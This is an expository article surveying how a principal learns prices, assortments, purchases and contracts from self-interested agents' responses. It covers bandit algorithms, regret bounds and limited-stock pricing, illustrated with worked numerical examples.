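# Learning to Price, Choose Assortments, Buy and Pay When Self-Interested Agents Respond to the Offers

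## Offers, responses and the cost of learning

Economics and machine learning both study the problem of learning to make offers to self-interested people. One party, the principal, makes an offer, such as a price for a song, a fee for labelling a photograph, a page of products or a bonus for good work. The other party, the agent, responds in whatever way suits it best, using knowledge about itself that the principal lacks. The principal makes offers to one agent after another without knowing in advance which offer pays best. An algorithm has to work that out from the responses. Learning this way costs money because every offer made to learn something is also a real sale, purchase or job that might have gone better on other terms.

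Researchers studied learning and incentives separately before combining them. They have studied learning as the multi-armed bandit problem since a 1933 paper by Thompson, and Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the design of medical trials as its original application. Economists worked out the theory of incentives decades later. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit the standard model to Holmström (1979) and to Grossman and Hart (1983). Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton combined the two subjects in a 2003 paper about a seller who posts prices for a good in unlimited supply. In the citation for its *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the IEEE Computer Society credits that paper with starting the study of learning from posted prices.

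### One round

Selling, buying, choosing a product range and paying for work all follow the same protocol.

1. The principal posts an offer.
2. An agent arrives with a private type: what it knows about itself and the principal does not, such as its value for a good or its cost of working.
3. The agent gives its best response, the choice (refusal included) with the highest expected benefit under the current offer.
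4. The principal sees that response, or only its result, and collects what the round earns.
5. The agent leaves and the next one arrives.

| Case | What the principal offers | What the agent can do | What the principal sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | One unit of a good at price p | Buy or leave | Whether the agent bought |
| Procurement price | Payment p for one item or task | Supply it or refuse | Whether the agent supplied it |
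| Assortment | A set of products | Pick one or none | Which product the agent picked, if any |
| Contract | A payment for each possible outcome | Refuse, or accept and choose how hard to work | The outcome, but not the effort |

A buyer who values a song at 0.70 gains 0.10 by buying it at 0.60, but would lose 0.10 at 0.80 and so leaves. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys and never learns the 0.70 valuation. In *Online Learning in Online Auctions*, Blum, Kumar and colleagues compare this with an auction, where each buyer at least submits a bid.

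Slivkins points out that a buyer who accepts a price of 0.60 would also accept any lower price, and one who refuses it would also refuse any higher price, so the seller learns something about prices it has not offered. A principal offering contracts cannot draw such inferences. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) identify this as their main difficulty in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, a study of employers who pay online workers for small tasks. Their algorithm has no information linking the payments in a contract to what the contract will earn.

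Buying also differs from selling in how it uses up limited resources, as Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) describe in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. An accepted selling price p earns the seller p and uses up one item of stock, while an accepted buying price p gets the buyer one item and uses up p of the budget.

### Regret

The usual measure of what learning costs is regret: how much less the algorithm earns over all rounds than a stated benchmark. In the simplest case the benchmark is the best fixed offer, the one a principal who knew everything about the population of agents would post every time. If that offer earns μ* per round on average, and the offer posted in round t earns μ_t on average, then after T rounds

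R(T) = T·μ* − (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_T).

For a seller, the averages come from the demand curve D(p), the probability that a randomly arriving buyer accepts price p. Posting p earns p·D(p) per buyer on average. Suppose buyers' values are uniform on [0,1], so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then D(p) = 1 − p, and the average revenue p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A price of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per buyer, so posting it to 1,000 buyers gives a regret of 1,000 × (0.25 − 0.24) = 10.

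A loss of ten units out of 250 is small and hard to detect. If the seller tried each price on 1,000 buyers, revenue at 0.5 would be 10 higher on average, but the difference would have a standard deviation of about 12. The worse price would therefore look better roughly one time in five.

The right benchmark for the cost of learning depends partly on whether stock can run out. With unlimited stock and a steady population, no policy beats the best fixed offer. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show how this fails when stock is limited. Suppose a principal has 100 units of each of two resources and can make two offers, each of which earns 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. Either offer alone earns 100 before its resource runs out, while alternating between them earns 200. Their benchmark is therefore the best policy that can change its offer as stock runs down, which is much harder to match.

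Ho and colleagues instead weaken the benchmark. They compare the algorithm with the best contract in a chosen set, such as all contracts that pay in whole cents, because matching the best of all possible contracts seemed out of reach of their techniques. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) uses the contract that would have done best on the actual sequence of agents. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, measure a seller's lost revenue against what a truthful buyer would have paid. Because these benchmarks differ, the papers' regret figures are not directly comparable.

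### Exploration, exploitation and the UCB rule

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among K options, called arms, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines that look identical but pay differently. If a seller limits itself to K prices, each price is an arm.

Learning is difficult because the seller's own choices determine what data it gets. *Exploitation* means posting the offer that looks best so far, while *exploration* means posting another one to learn more about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes these as competing goals and shows that the greedy strategy, which only exploits, fails.

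A greedy seller can end up always charging the worse of two prices. Suppose buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller can charge 0.5 or 0.9. The seller posts each price once, then always posts the one with the higher average revenue so far. The first buyer refuses 0.5 with probability 0.5, and the second accepts 0.9 with probability 0.1, so both happen one time in twenty. When they do, the average revenue is zero for 0.5 and stays above zero for 0.9, so the seller posts 0.9 forever. That price earns an average of 0.09 per buyer, compared with 0.25 for the other, so the seller loses 0.16 a round, or about 1,600 over 10,000 rounds.

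The simplest fix is to explore first, posting each price N times and then committing to the one that did best. Better algorithms use the results so far to decide how much more to explore each price. The best known is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a version called UCB1, which works as follows when the arms are prices.

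1. Post each price once.
2. For each price, keep its average revenue so far and the number n of times it has come up.
3. Add to the average a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and ln is the natural logarithm.
4. Post the price with the highest total.
5. Update that price's average and count, and go back to step 3.

Suppose the seller has now met 1,000 buyers:

| Price | Times posted | Average revenue | Bonus | Total |
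|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.25 | 0.152 | 0.402 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 0.24 | 0.215 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.372 | 0.462 |

The price of 0.9 has by far the worst average, but the next buyer gets it because the seller has tried it least. If its average stays at 0.09, about four more offers bring its total below that of 0.6, and the rule chooses a different price. The rule can return to a price because its average is high or because the seller has tried it few times, and the second reason weakens with each offer of that price.

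The proof that this works is short. The bonus is large enough that a price's true mean almost never lies above its total. For a given number of tries Auer and colleagues bound the chance of that at t⁻⁴, which is one in a trillion at t = 1,000. So the best price's total is at least μ*, and any price that the rule posts instead must have a total at least as high. But the posted price's total is almost never more than its own true mean plus two bonuses. Its shortfall Δ is therefore at most 2√(2 ln t / n), and turning this around gives

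n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ².

A price that is worse by Δ is offered at most about that often. The price of 0.9, with Δ = 0.16, is offered at most about 2,900 times in 10,000 rounds, for a total cost of at most about 460. These are worst-case figures, and the bonus used to derive them is very cautious.

Auer and colleagues ran simulations with 2 or 10 arms, 100,000 plays and 100 repetitions. A variant of UCB1 with a smaller bonus, which accounts for how much each arm's results vary, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. A simpler method, which usually plays the arm that has done best so far and plays a random arm with a probability that shrinks over time, did best when well tuned. Its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong, and a seller facing an unknown market has no obvious way to tune it. This is a good practical reason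 to prefer the UCB family.

### What the rates mean

Theorists mostly report how regret grows with the number of rounds T, and three rates are common. The table omits constants and uses the example of a seller whose buyers have uniformly distributed values. In that example, the best price earns 2,500 from 10,000 buyers.

| Regret grows like | At T = 10,000 | Share of the best revenue | At T = 1,000,000 | Share of the best revenue |
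|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 9 | 0.4% | 14 | under 0.01% |
| √T | 100 | 4% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 19% | 10,000 | 4% |

At all three rates the loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually learns. Reducing the average loss to 0.01 per buyer takes about 650 buyers at the logarithmic rate, 10,000 at the square-root rate and a million at the T^(2/3) rate. A shop with a few thousand customers a year would need hundreds of years to serve a million.

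Exploring first gives the T^(2/3) rate. If two prices are tried N times each, the averages are off by at most about √(2 ln T / N), so the loss is roughly N from the trial phase plus T times that error afterwards. Slivkins balances the two terms by setting N = T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), which is about 970 trials of each price for T = 10,000 buyers.

UCB1 satisfies both of the faster bounds, the logarithmic and the square-root. The logarithmic bound adds a loss of 8 ln T / Δ for each inferior price, so it is strong when the gaps are wide but useless when they are narrow. For example, prices of 0.6 and 0.5 differ by only 0.01 in expected revenue, and by this bound separating them could take 737,000 offers, far more than the seller has buyers. But a seller who never separates them loses at most 0.01 a round, or 100 in all. Slivkins derives the square-root bound by using this per-round limit for the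 small gaps and applying the logarithmic bound to the rest, which gives a total loss of order √(KT ln T) whatever the gaps are.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Slivkins proves that for any algorithm, and any given K and T, some instance forces a regret of order √(KT). In the hard case, one arm is better than all the others by an amount too small to detect in time. The *minimax rate* is the growth rate of regret that the best algorithm can guarantee in the worst case of a stated class of problems. It is √T for K unrelated arms, but T^(2/3) or worse for some kinds of offer, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower rate for those.

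The factors multiplying √T still matter. With K = 10 prices and T = 10,000 buyers, a bound of √(KT ln T) is about 960, nearly ten times √T.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, names two ways the principal can be uninformed, and both names are still used. *Hidden information* means that the agent has observed something the principal has not, such as a buyer's value for a song or a worker's cost of doing a task. *Hidden action* means that the agent does something the principal cannot watch, typically choosing how much effort to make. Arrow's examples include a patient who cannot check how diligent the physician is, and stockholders who cannot follow a manager's decisions in detail.

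Adverse selection is the older name for hidden information, and moral hazard is the older name for hidden action. Both terms come from insurance, where a life insurer cannot tell which applicants are likely to die young and a fire insurer cannot see how careful a policyholder is with matches. Arrow thought the terms fit only special cases.

Hidden action is a problem only when the result also depends on luck, because otherwise the principal could infer the effort from the result. In a simple example from Ho and colleagues, a worker chooses between low effort, which costs nothing and always produces poor work, and high effort, which produces good work with some probability. An employer who receives poor work cannot tell whether the worker made a low effort or was unlucky.

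A posted price involves only hidden information, because the buyer can only buy or leave and the seller sees which. Paying by outcome is the usual way to handle hidden effort, but it typically has to handle hidden information as well. In Ho and colleagues' model, a worker's type consists of the cost to that worker of each level of effort and the probability that each level leads to each outcome. The employer observes neither the type nor the effort. If the worker can only accept or refuse the task, the model reduces to ordinary posted pricing.

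### The default assumptions

Whether an offer can be treated as an arm with a fixed average gain depends on who arrives and how both sides behave. In the standard model, a new agent arrives each round and is *myopic*, meaning it considers only the current offer. Slivkins's example is a store whose customer "buys (or not) and leaves forever". A buyer who expects to return may refuse an acceptable price, hoping for a lower one later, and the record of refusals then no longer measures demand.

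Agents' types come from a fixed distribution that the principal does not know, so what the principal learns from earlier agents still holds for later ones. Kleinberg and Leighton also studied two other settings, one in which every buyer has the same value and one in which an adversary picks the values.

Agents are also assumed to give their true best response. Ho and colleagues acknowledge considerable research suggesting that real workers often do not, but say their results do not rely heavily on this assumption.

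Finally, the principal keeps to the posted offer. This hardly matters with a price, because the buyer pays and takes the good at once. It matters with a contract, because the agent makes the effort before the outcome appears, and by then the principal would save money by not paying. An agent who expected this would make no effort.

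## Learning a demand curve from yes-or-no answers

To find the best fixed price, a seller has to learn the demand curve, but each buyer provides only one bit of information about it, as Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2019) stress in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*.

When buyers differ, a single answer mostly reflects which buyer happened to arrive. Suppose 40% of buyers would accept a price of 0.60. After 100 offers at that price, the seller's estimate of this share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and it takes 2,400 offers to reduce it to 1 point. Even then the seller knows little about other prices. At least 40% of buyers would accept 0.50, but the true figure could be 45% or 95%.

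*Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions* (Bubeck, Devanur and colleagues, 2017) collects bounds on how many more rounds a seller needs when buyers reveal only whether they accept a price. A seller who sees each buyer's value after the sale, as in an auction with bids, needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to guarantee all but a fraction ε of what the best fixed price earns. A seller who sees only acceptances and refusals needs on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 1%, that is 10,000 rounds versus a million, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the prices.

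Sellers post prices anyway because posted prices are easy for buyers. Kleinberg (2005), in *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets*, notes that a buyer facing a posted price only has to judge whether the good is worth that much, and need not reveal anything more. The price also does not depend on the buyer's answer, so a buyer who comes once has no reason to lie.

Kleinberg's thesis also proves the results he and Leighton published in 2003, but only sketches the proof of one of the lower bounds. Kleinberg and Leighton assume unlimited stock and values between 0 and 1, and they study three kinds of buyers. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors.

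| Buyers | Regret grows like | At T = 10,000 | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same unknown value | log log T | 4 | 4 |
| Values vary at random, and revenue has one smooth peak | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| An adversary picks the values | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |

### Identical buyers

If every buyer has the same value, an acceptance at 0.50 proves that the value is at least 0.50, and a refusal at 0.75 proves that it is below 0.75. A price slightly above the value loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below it loses only a little revenue. A good search therefore approaches the value from below and tolerates very few refusals, rather than simply halving the range of possible values each time.

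Kleinberg and Leighton's search does this with steps that shrink very quickly. This is the version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use:

1. Keep an interval from a to b that must contain the value. Start with 0 to 1 and a step size ε of 1/2.
2. Offer a + ε, a + 2ε and so on, until a buyer refuses or the next price would be b.
3. Shrink the interval to the single step that must contain the value, and replace ε by ε².
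4. Once the interval is shorter than 1/T, offer its lower end to all remaining buyers.

Here is the search for 10,000 buyers who all value a song at 0.70.

| Step size | Prices offered | Answers | Interval afterwards | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Accepted | 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | Refused | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1/16 | 0.5625, 0.625, 0.6875 | All accepted | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.23 |
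| 1/256 | 0.6914, 0.6953, 0.6992, 0.7031 | Last one refused | 0.6992 to 0.7031 | 0.71 |
| 1/65,536 | 52 prices from 0.69923 upwards | Last one refused | 0.699997 to 0.700012 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.699997 to the other 9,939 buyers | All accepted | Unchanged | 0.03 |

The total loss is about 2.6, out of a possible 7,000. Halving the interval each time would lose about 5.7 on the same buyers, because they would refuse seven of the first 14 offers.

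The regret stays this small because the seller loses at most 2 at each step size. While the step size is ε, the interval is about √ε long, because √ε was the previous step size. The seller therefore makes at most about 1/√ε offers and loses at most √ε on each accepted one, or at most 1 in total. At most one buyer refuses at each step size, which loses at most 1 more. Repeated squaring takes ε from 1/2 to 1/T in about log₂ log₂ T rounds. Kleinberg's exact bound is 2⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 4, which is 12 for 10,000 buyers and 14 for a million. A seller who does not know T can alternate between searching and selling at the lower end of the interval, which raises the maximum loss per step size from 2 to 3.

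Kleinberg also proves that no strategy beats the log log T rate. He divides the buyers into phases that grow very rapidly in length. In each phase, a seller that raises the price past the middle of the remaining interval has an even chance of a refusal, which loses a whole sale, while one that stays below the middle has an even chance of underselling to every buyer in the phase. Either way, the seller loses at least 1/128 on average per phase, and there are about log log T phases.

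The same search appears in recent work on markets with more than one party. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies an intermediary that quotes one price to a seller and another to a buyer. Its algorithm holds the buyer's price fixed and lowers the seller's price until the seller refuses, then holds the seller's price fixed and raises the buyer's until the buyer refuses. Each such round adds a constant amount of regret, and total profit regret is again of order log log T. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) obtains the same rate when several buyers respond to each offer, because all of them refuse at most once per step size.

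### Buyers who differ

When values vary from buyer to buyer, the seller learns very little from one refusal. It has to post a price many times to learn how often buyers accept it, so it can test only a limited number of prices, and the main design question is how many.

Kleinberg answers this question for demand curves whose revenue curve p·D(p) has a single highest point, strictly between 0 and 1, and bends downwards there. The seller considers only the K prices 1/K, 2/K, …, 1 and uses the UCB1 rule to choose among them. The seller loses money in two ways.

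*The grid misses the best price.* Some grid price lies within 1/K of the best price. Near a smooth peak, revenue falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so this grid price loses at most about 1/K² per buyer, or T/K² over T buyers.

*The seller has to find out which grid price is best.* If a price earns Δ less than the best one, UCB1 loses about ln T / Δ in revenue on it before mostly ceasing to offer it. A price j grid steps from the best earns about j²/K² less, so the loss on it is about K² ln T / j². The total over all the prices is at most a constant times K² ln T, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

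The total loss is therefore about

T/K² + K² ln T.

The two terms are equal when K⁴ = T / ln T, which gives K = (T / ln T)^(1/4) and a regret of order √(T ln T). The grid is coarse, with six prices for 10,000 buyers and 17 for a million. If the 10,000 buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, the nearest of the six prices is at most 1/12 from the best one, so restricting prices to the grid loses at most 69 of a possible 2,500 in revenue.

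The shape of the peak affects both terms. A seller who used only the general bound of √(KT ln T) for K unrelated prices would choose about T^(1/5) prices and could guarantee only that regret stays below about T^(3/5). For a million buyers, that bound is roughly 4,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, point out the practical drawback that the seller needs to know T to choose the grid. Kleinberg's remedy is to guess a small T and, whenever that many buyers have arrived, start again with the guess doubled, which leaves the rate unchanged.

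### Why the square root of T is the limit

No pricing strategy can improve on √T here, because the prices that earn the most are also the ones from which the seller learns the least. Kleinberg proves this with a family of demand curves, one for each number t between 0.3 and 0.4. Near its best price, each curve has the form

D(p) = (2t − p) / (7t²).

The best price is t, and it earns 1/7 per buyer whatever t is, so the seller only needs to find t. At a price of 0.35, the demand curves for t = 0.35 and t = 0.36 give sale probabilities of 0.4082 and 0.4078, which are almost impossible to tell apart. At a price of 0.45, the probabilities are 0.292 and 0.298. This difference is about 20 times larger, so the seller needs roughly 1/400 as many buyers to detect it. But if t is 0.35, charging 0.45 earns only 0.131 per buyer instead of 0.143.

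A price at any distance h from the peak loses revenue in proportion to h² and yields information about t at most in proportion to h². The total information is therefore at most a constant times the total regret. Narrowing t down to within ε takes information of order 1/ε², so it costs regret of order 1/ε². If the seller stops there, its price is off by about ε, which costs ε² for each of the T buyers. The sum 1/ε² + Tε² is smallest at ε = T^(−1/4), where it equals 2√T.

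Kleinberg's result is stronger than the usual lower bound for bandits, in which the hard case depends on the number of rounds, T. He draws one curve at random from the family, independently of T and the seller's strategy, and shows that the strategy's regret has zero probability of growing more slowly than √T. He also sketches an extension to much broader families of smooth curves, so sellers should expect this rate in ordinary markets as well as artificial ones.

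### Narrow peaks and adversarial buyers

In the hardest of the three cases, an adversary who knows the seller's strategy, but not its random choices, fixes all the buyers' values in advance. The benchmark is the best single price in hindsight. UCB1 no longer works because past averages may not help predict future buyers' values. Kleinberg instead uses Exp3, an algorithm that picks prices at random and gradually favours those with higher estimated revenue. Blum and colleagues had already used it for online auctions.

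Without a smooth peak, the grid loses more revenue. Rounding the best price down to the nearest grid price loses no sales, but it gives up as much as 1/K per buyer, or T/K in all. Exp3 adds regret of order √(TK ln K). These two losses are equal, up to constants, when K is about (T / ln T)^(1/3), or about ten prices for 10,000 buyers. The total regret is then of order T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3).

The matching lower bound starts from the demand curve D(p) = 1/(2p) for prices from 1/2 to 1, so every price in that range earns 1/2. It then shifts a few buyers' values so that revenue is higher by ε in one narrow band of prices, of width 1/K. The seller has to try about K places to find the band, and it runs out of time if ε is around √(K/T) or smaller. The gain ε also cannot exceed about 1/K, because raising a price never adds buyers, so revenue can rise by no more than the price does. Both limits allow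 ε = T^(−1/3) with K = T^(1/3), and a seller that misses the band then loses εT = T^(2/3) in revenue.

The buyers in this construction are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the slow rate does not require an adversary. Kleinberg attributes the gap between √T and T^(2/3) mainly to whether the demand curve is smooth or has sharp features. A sudden loss of customers above some price, such as a rival's, is therefore a bigger concern for a seller than hostile buyers.

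Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which buyers fall into K groups and everyone in a group has the same value. For example, an advertiser might value a web visitor based on the visitor's market segment. Demand is then a step function, and the best price is always one of the K values. Their algorithm searches for the steps by posting each test price many times, then runs UCB1 on the values it has found. Its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms and a constant that becomes very large when two values are close together. No algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(KT) once T is at least K³, even if it knows the K values in advance.

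### How a seller can stop learning

Instead of running bandit algorithms, many sellers fit a demand curve to past sales, charge the best price for that curve, and refit it as new sales come in. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report which found that such pricing was common in many industries and that pricing executives rarely experimented. But a wrong curve can fit the data perfectly at the price the seller keeps charging.

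Suppose the true demand curve is either 1 − p or 0.8 − 0.6p.

| Price | Sale probability if D(p) = 1 − p | Revenue | Sale probability if D(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.4 | 0.267 |

A seller who believes the demand curve is 1 − p charges 0.5 and expects half the buyers to buy. If the curve is really 0.8 − 0.6p, half of them still buy at that price, so the seller has no reason to doubt the wrong curve. The best price is 2/3, and charging 0.5 instead loses 4/15 − 1/4 = 1/60 per buyer, or about 167 over 10,000 buyers. Even a million more sales at 0.5 would not correct the mistake, which does not depend on bad luck in the first offers, as the greedy seller's failure did in section one.

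Economists call such a price *uninformative*, because every demand curve under consideration gives the same sale probability there. They call the failure *incomplete learning*. In this example, the seller can avoid it by making about 560 offers at 2/3, which is enough to tell a sale probability of 1/3 from one of 0.4 with a 5% chance of error. These offers lose about 16 in expected revenue if the true curve is 1 − p and nothing if it is 0.8 − 0.6p.

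A seller can stop learning while it still considers more than one demand curve possible. Suppose the true curve is either 1 − p, with a best price of 0.5, or 0.64 − 0.4p, with a best price of 0.8. A seller who gives the first curve a probability of 4/9 and maximises expected revenue will charge 0.6. Both curves predict a sale probability of 0.4 at that price, so no answer changes the seller's beliefs, and it charges 0.6 forever, although neither curve makes that the best price. Keskin and Zeevi describe a general result of this kind that they proved with Harrison in 2012. With two possible demand models and a single uninformative price, always charging the price that looks best leads either to the true best price or to the uninformative one, each with positive probability.

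Rothschild had found a different form of the problem in 1974. In his model, as Kleinberg summarises it, a seller chooses between two prices, starts with known prior beliefs about demand, and values future revenue less than present revenue. Even the optimal policy may settle on the worse price after finitely many trials. An experiment costs money now and its benefits come later, so at some point the discounted benefits are too small to justify it. This reason to stop experimenting doesn't apply to a seller who cares about total revenue over a long horizon, so the rates in this section assume no discounting.

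The remedies all force the seller to vary its prices. Keskin and Zeevi describe two from other researchers:

- Broder and Rusmevichientong divide the selling period into cycles of increasing length. Each cycle opens with a few fixed test prices, and for the rest of it the seller charges the price that looks best.
- Den Boer and Zwart bar the seller from a small interval of prices around any uninformative one.

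Keskin and Zeevi give general conditions under which a modified version of greedy pricing achieves the best possible rate. A simple calculation shows how much the price needs to vary. If the seller sets the price for buyer number t about t^(−1/4) away from the apparent optimum, the experiments cost about 1/√t in revenue per buyer, or about 2√T over T buyers. These experiments also keep the squared error in the estimated best price near 1/√t, so estimation errors cost about as much again. The deviation would be 0.1 for buyer 10,000 and about 0.03 for buyer 1,000,000.

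### Which assumptions speed learning up

Assuming that demand is a straight line does not improve the √T rate, even though the seller then has only two numbers to learn. Keskin and Zeevi prove this by tracking S_t, the total squared distance between the best price and the prices posted up to round t, on average and in the worst case. They show that

S_T ≥ c₀/(c₁ + S_1) + c₀/(c₁ + S_2) + … + c₀/(c₁ + S_(T−1)),

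where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. Each term is the smallest error the seller can hope for in the next round, given how widely it has varied its prices so far. Since S_t only grows, every term is at least c₀/(c₁ + S_T). So S_T(c₁ + S_T) is at least c₀(T − 1), and S_T must grow at least as fast as √T. With linear demand, regret is S_T multiplied by the slope of the line, so it grows at least as fast too.

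The useful assumptions are those that rule out uninformative prices. If the seller in the earlier example knew that everyone would take the good for free, it could rule out 0.8 − 0.6p, under which a fifth of buyers would refuse the good at a price of zero. The only straight line that starts at 1 and gives a sale probability of 0.5 at a price of 0.5 is 1 − p. Every positive price now helps to identify the curve, so the seller learns while charging the price that looks best. After t sales the squared error in its price is about 1/t, and so is the revenue lost on the next sale. The total loss over T sales is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or about ln T. Broder and Rusmevichientong proved logarithmic bounds for demand models of this kind, which they call *well-separated*.

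Keskin and Zeevi get the same regret rate from an assumption they consider more realistic. A bank that has offered loans at one interest rate for years knows almost exactly how many customers accept it, but not how they would respond to another. Knowing one point on a linear demand curve leaves only the slope to learn, and the minimum regret falls from order √T to order log T. This improvement requires the best price to be some distance from the current one. Offers close to the current price reveal almost nothing about the slope, so a bank whose interest rate is already nearly right would learn slowly, although it would also gain little from changing the rate.

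A weaker assumption comes from *revealed preference*, the principle that choices show what people want. A buyer who accepts one price would accept any lower one, so the demand curve never rises. This lets the seller discard prices without trying them. If a price of 0.5 earns 0.25, no price below 0.25 can do better, because a price p can never earn more than p. If only 20% of buyers accept 0.8, no price above 0.8 can earn more than 0.2. These deductions spare the seller many offers, but they do not change the worst-case rate, because Kleinberg's T^(2/3) lower bound already applies to buyers whose single value determines their answer to every price.

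Bubeck and colleagues show a case where it does help to know that a price p earns at most p. Earlier bounds grew with the highest value a buyer might have, so a seller who entered a cautious upper limit of 1,000 for a product whose best price was 10 got a guarantee 100 times weaker than necessary. The bound for their algorithm grows with the best fixed price instead, multiplied by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the limit. This matters to a shop that runs one algorithm over thousands of products and cannot set a sensible range for each by hand.

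Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that knowing a minimum size for every group of buyers can also nearly restore the logarithmic rate. Suppose half of all buyers value the good at 0.5 and the rest at zero. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per buyer on average. In another market, half value it at 0.5, 10% at 0.45 and the rest at zero, so a price of 0.45 would earn 0.27. A seller who charges 0.5 sells to half the buyers in both markets, so it must keep checking lower prices, and this costs more when the hidden group is smaller. With three or more possible values, this forces regret of order √T in the worst case. A seller who knows a minimum size for every group can stop checking after a while, and its regret grows only slightly faster than log T.

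### Pricing with customer features

So far, apart from experiments, the seller has charged every buyer the same price. But sellers often know something about each customer or product, such as a borrower's income or the size of a flat. The IEEE Computer Society's award citation lists pricing with such information among the lines of research that the 2003 paper started. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents pricing as a bandit problem where economic structure gives tighter regret bounds.

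The standard model describes a buyer by d numbers x₁, …, x_d and assumes that the buyer's value is

v = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + noise.

The seller does not know the weights θ. The noise covers everything that the features leave out. The benchmark is a seller who knows the weights and the noise distribution and charges each buyer the best price for that buyer's features. The model assumes the features are accurate, although buyers who can misreport them may have good reason to.

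The regret rate depends on what the seller knows about the noise. If the seller knows the noise distribution exactly, every answer at every price is informative about the weights. Jianyu Xu and Yu-Xiang Wang proved in 2021 that regret of order d log T is then achievable, where d is the number of features and T the number of buyers. With ten features and 10,000 buyers, d ln T is about 92, only slightly below √T = 100. With a million buyers, d ln T is about 138 and √T is 1,000, so the advantage only shows at a large scale.

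Xu and Wang also proved that not knowing the variance of the noise raises the regret back to at least order √T. The two demand curves from the earlier example show why. The curve 1 − p describes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.8 − 0.6p describes values spread evenly between −1/3 and 4/3, where a negative value means the buyer would not take the good even for free. Both sets of values average 0.5 and differ only in their spread. A seller who knew the spread could work out the average, and therefore the best price, from the sale probability at 0.5. A seller who does not know the spread learns nothing about it at that price and has to give up revenue to test other prices.

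When the seller knows still less about the noise, the regret rate becomes that of a demand curve with narrow peaks. Tullii and colleagues showed in 2024 that a seller can keep regret to about T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when it assumes only that the noise distribution is *Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in price can change the sale probability only by a proportionally small amount. This rules out sudden jumps in demand but still allows narrow peaks in revenue, so the seller has to search on a fine grid of prices. A claim of logarithmic regret for a feature-based pricing system therefore depends on how well the seller knows the shape and spread of the noise, which past sales at a single price cannot establish.

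## Selling from limited stock and buying on a fixed budget

A seller who may run out of stock should not always charge the price that earns the most per buyer. Suppose a promoter has 1,000 tickets, and 10,000 buyers will arrive with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A price of 0.5 earns the most per buyer, but half the buyers accept it, so the tickets sell out after about 2,000 buyers and bring in 500. At 0.9 only a tenth of the buyers accept, so the tickets last almost to the end and bring in about 890.

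Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply*, adapt the UCB rule to this situation. Their algorithm scores each price by what it would earn over the whole sale instead of from one buyer. With B items and T buyers, the score is

p × min(B, T × D(p)),

with an optimistic estimate in place of the unknown D(p). The seller posts the price with the highest score. For any demand curve, regret against the best fixed price is at most of order (B log T)^(2/3), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound depends mainly on the stock. With 1,000 tickets, B^(2/3) is 100, and a hundredfold increase in buyers changes the bound only through the logarithm. For most familiar value distributions, such as the uniform and the normal, the rate falls to about √B when stock is small relative to the number of buyers, though the constant depends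 on the distribution.

These results use the best fixed price as the benchmark, which the first section showed can be too weak when resources are limited.

### The bandits-with-knapsacks model

The model that Badanidiyuru and colleagues call bandits with knapsacks covers both selling from stock and buying on a budget. The principal has K possible offers and a fixed budget of each of d resources. In every round it makes an offer, then sees a reward and how much of each resource was used. Each offer has a fixed distribution over these outcomes, which the principal does not know. The process stops when total use of any resource exceeds its budget, and the principal wants as much total reward as possible before then. Time is one of the resources, with a budget of T and one unit used per round.

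| Case | Answer | Reward | Stock or money used | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling at price p | Accepted | p | 1 item | 1 |
| Selling at price p | Refused | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buying at price p | Accepted | 1 item | p | 1 |
| Buying at price p | Refused | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The principal can also skip a round, for example by asking a price that nobody would pay.

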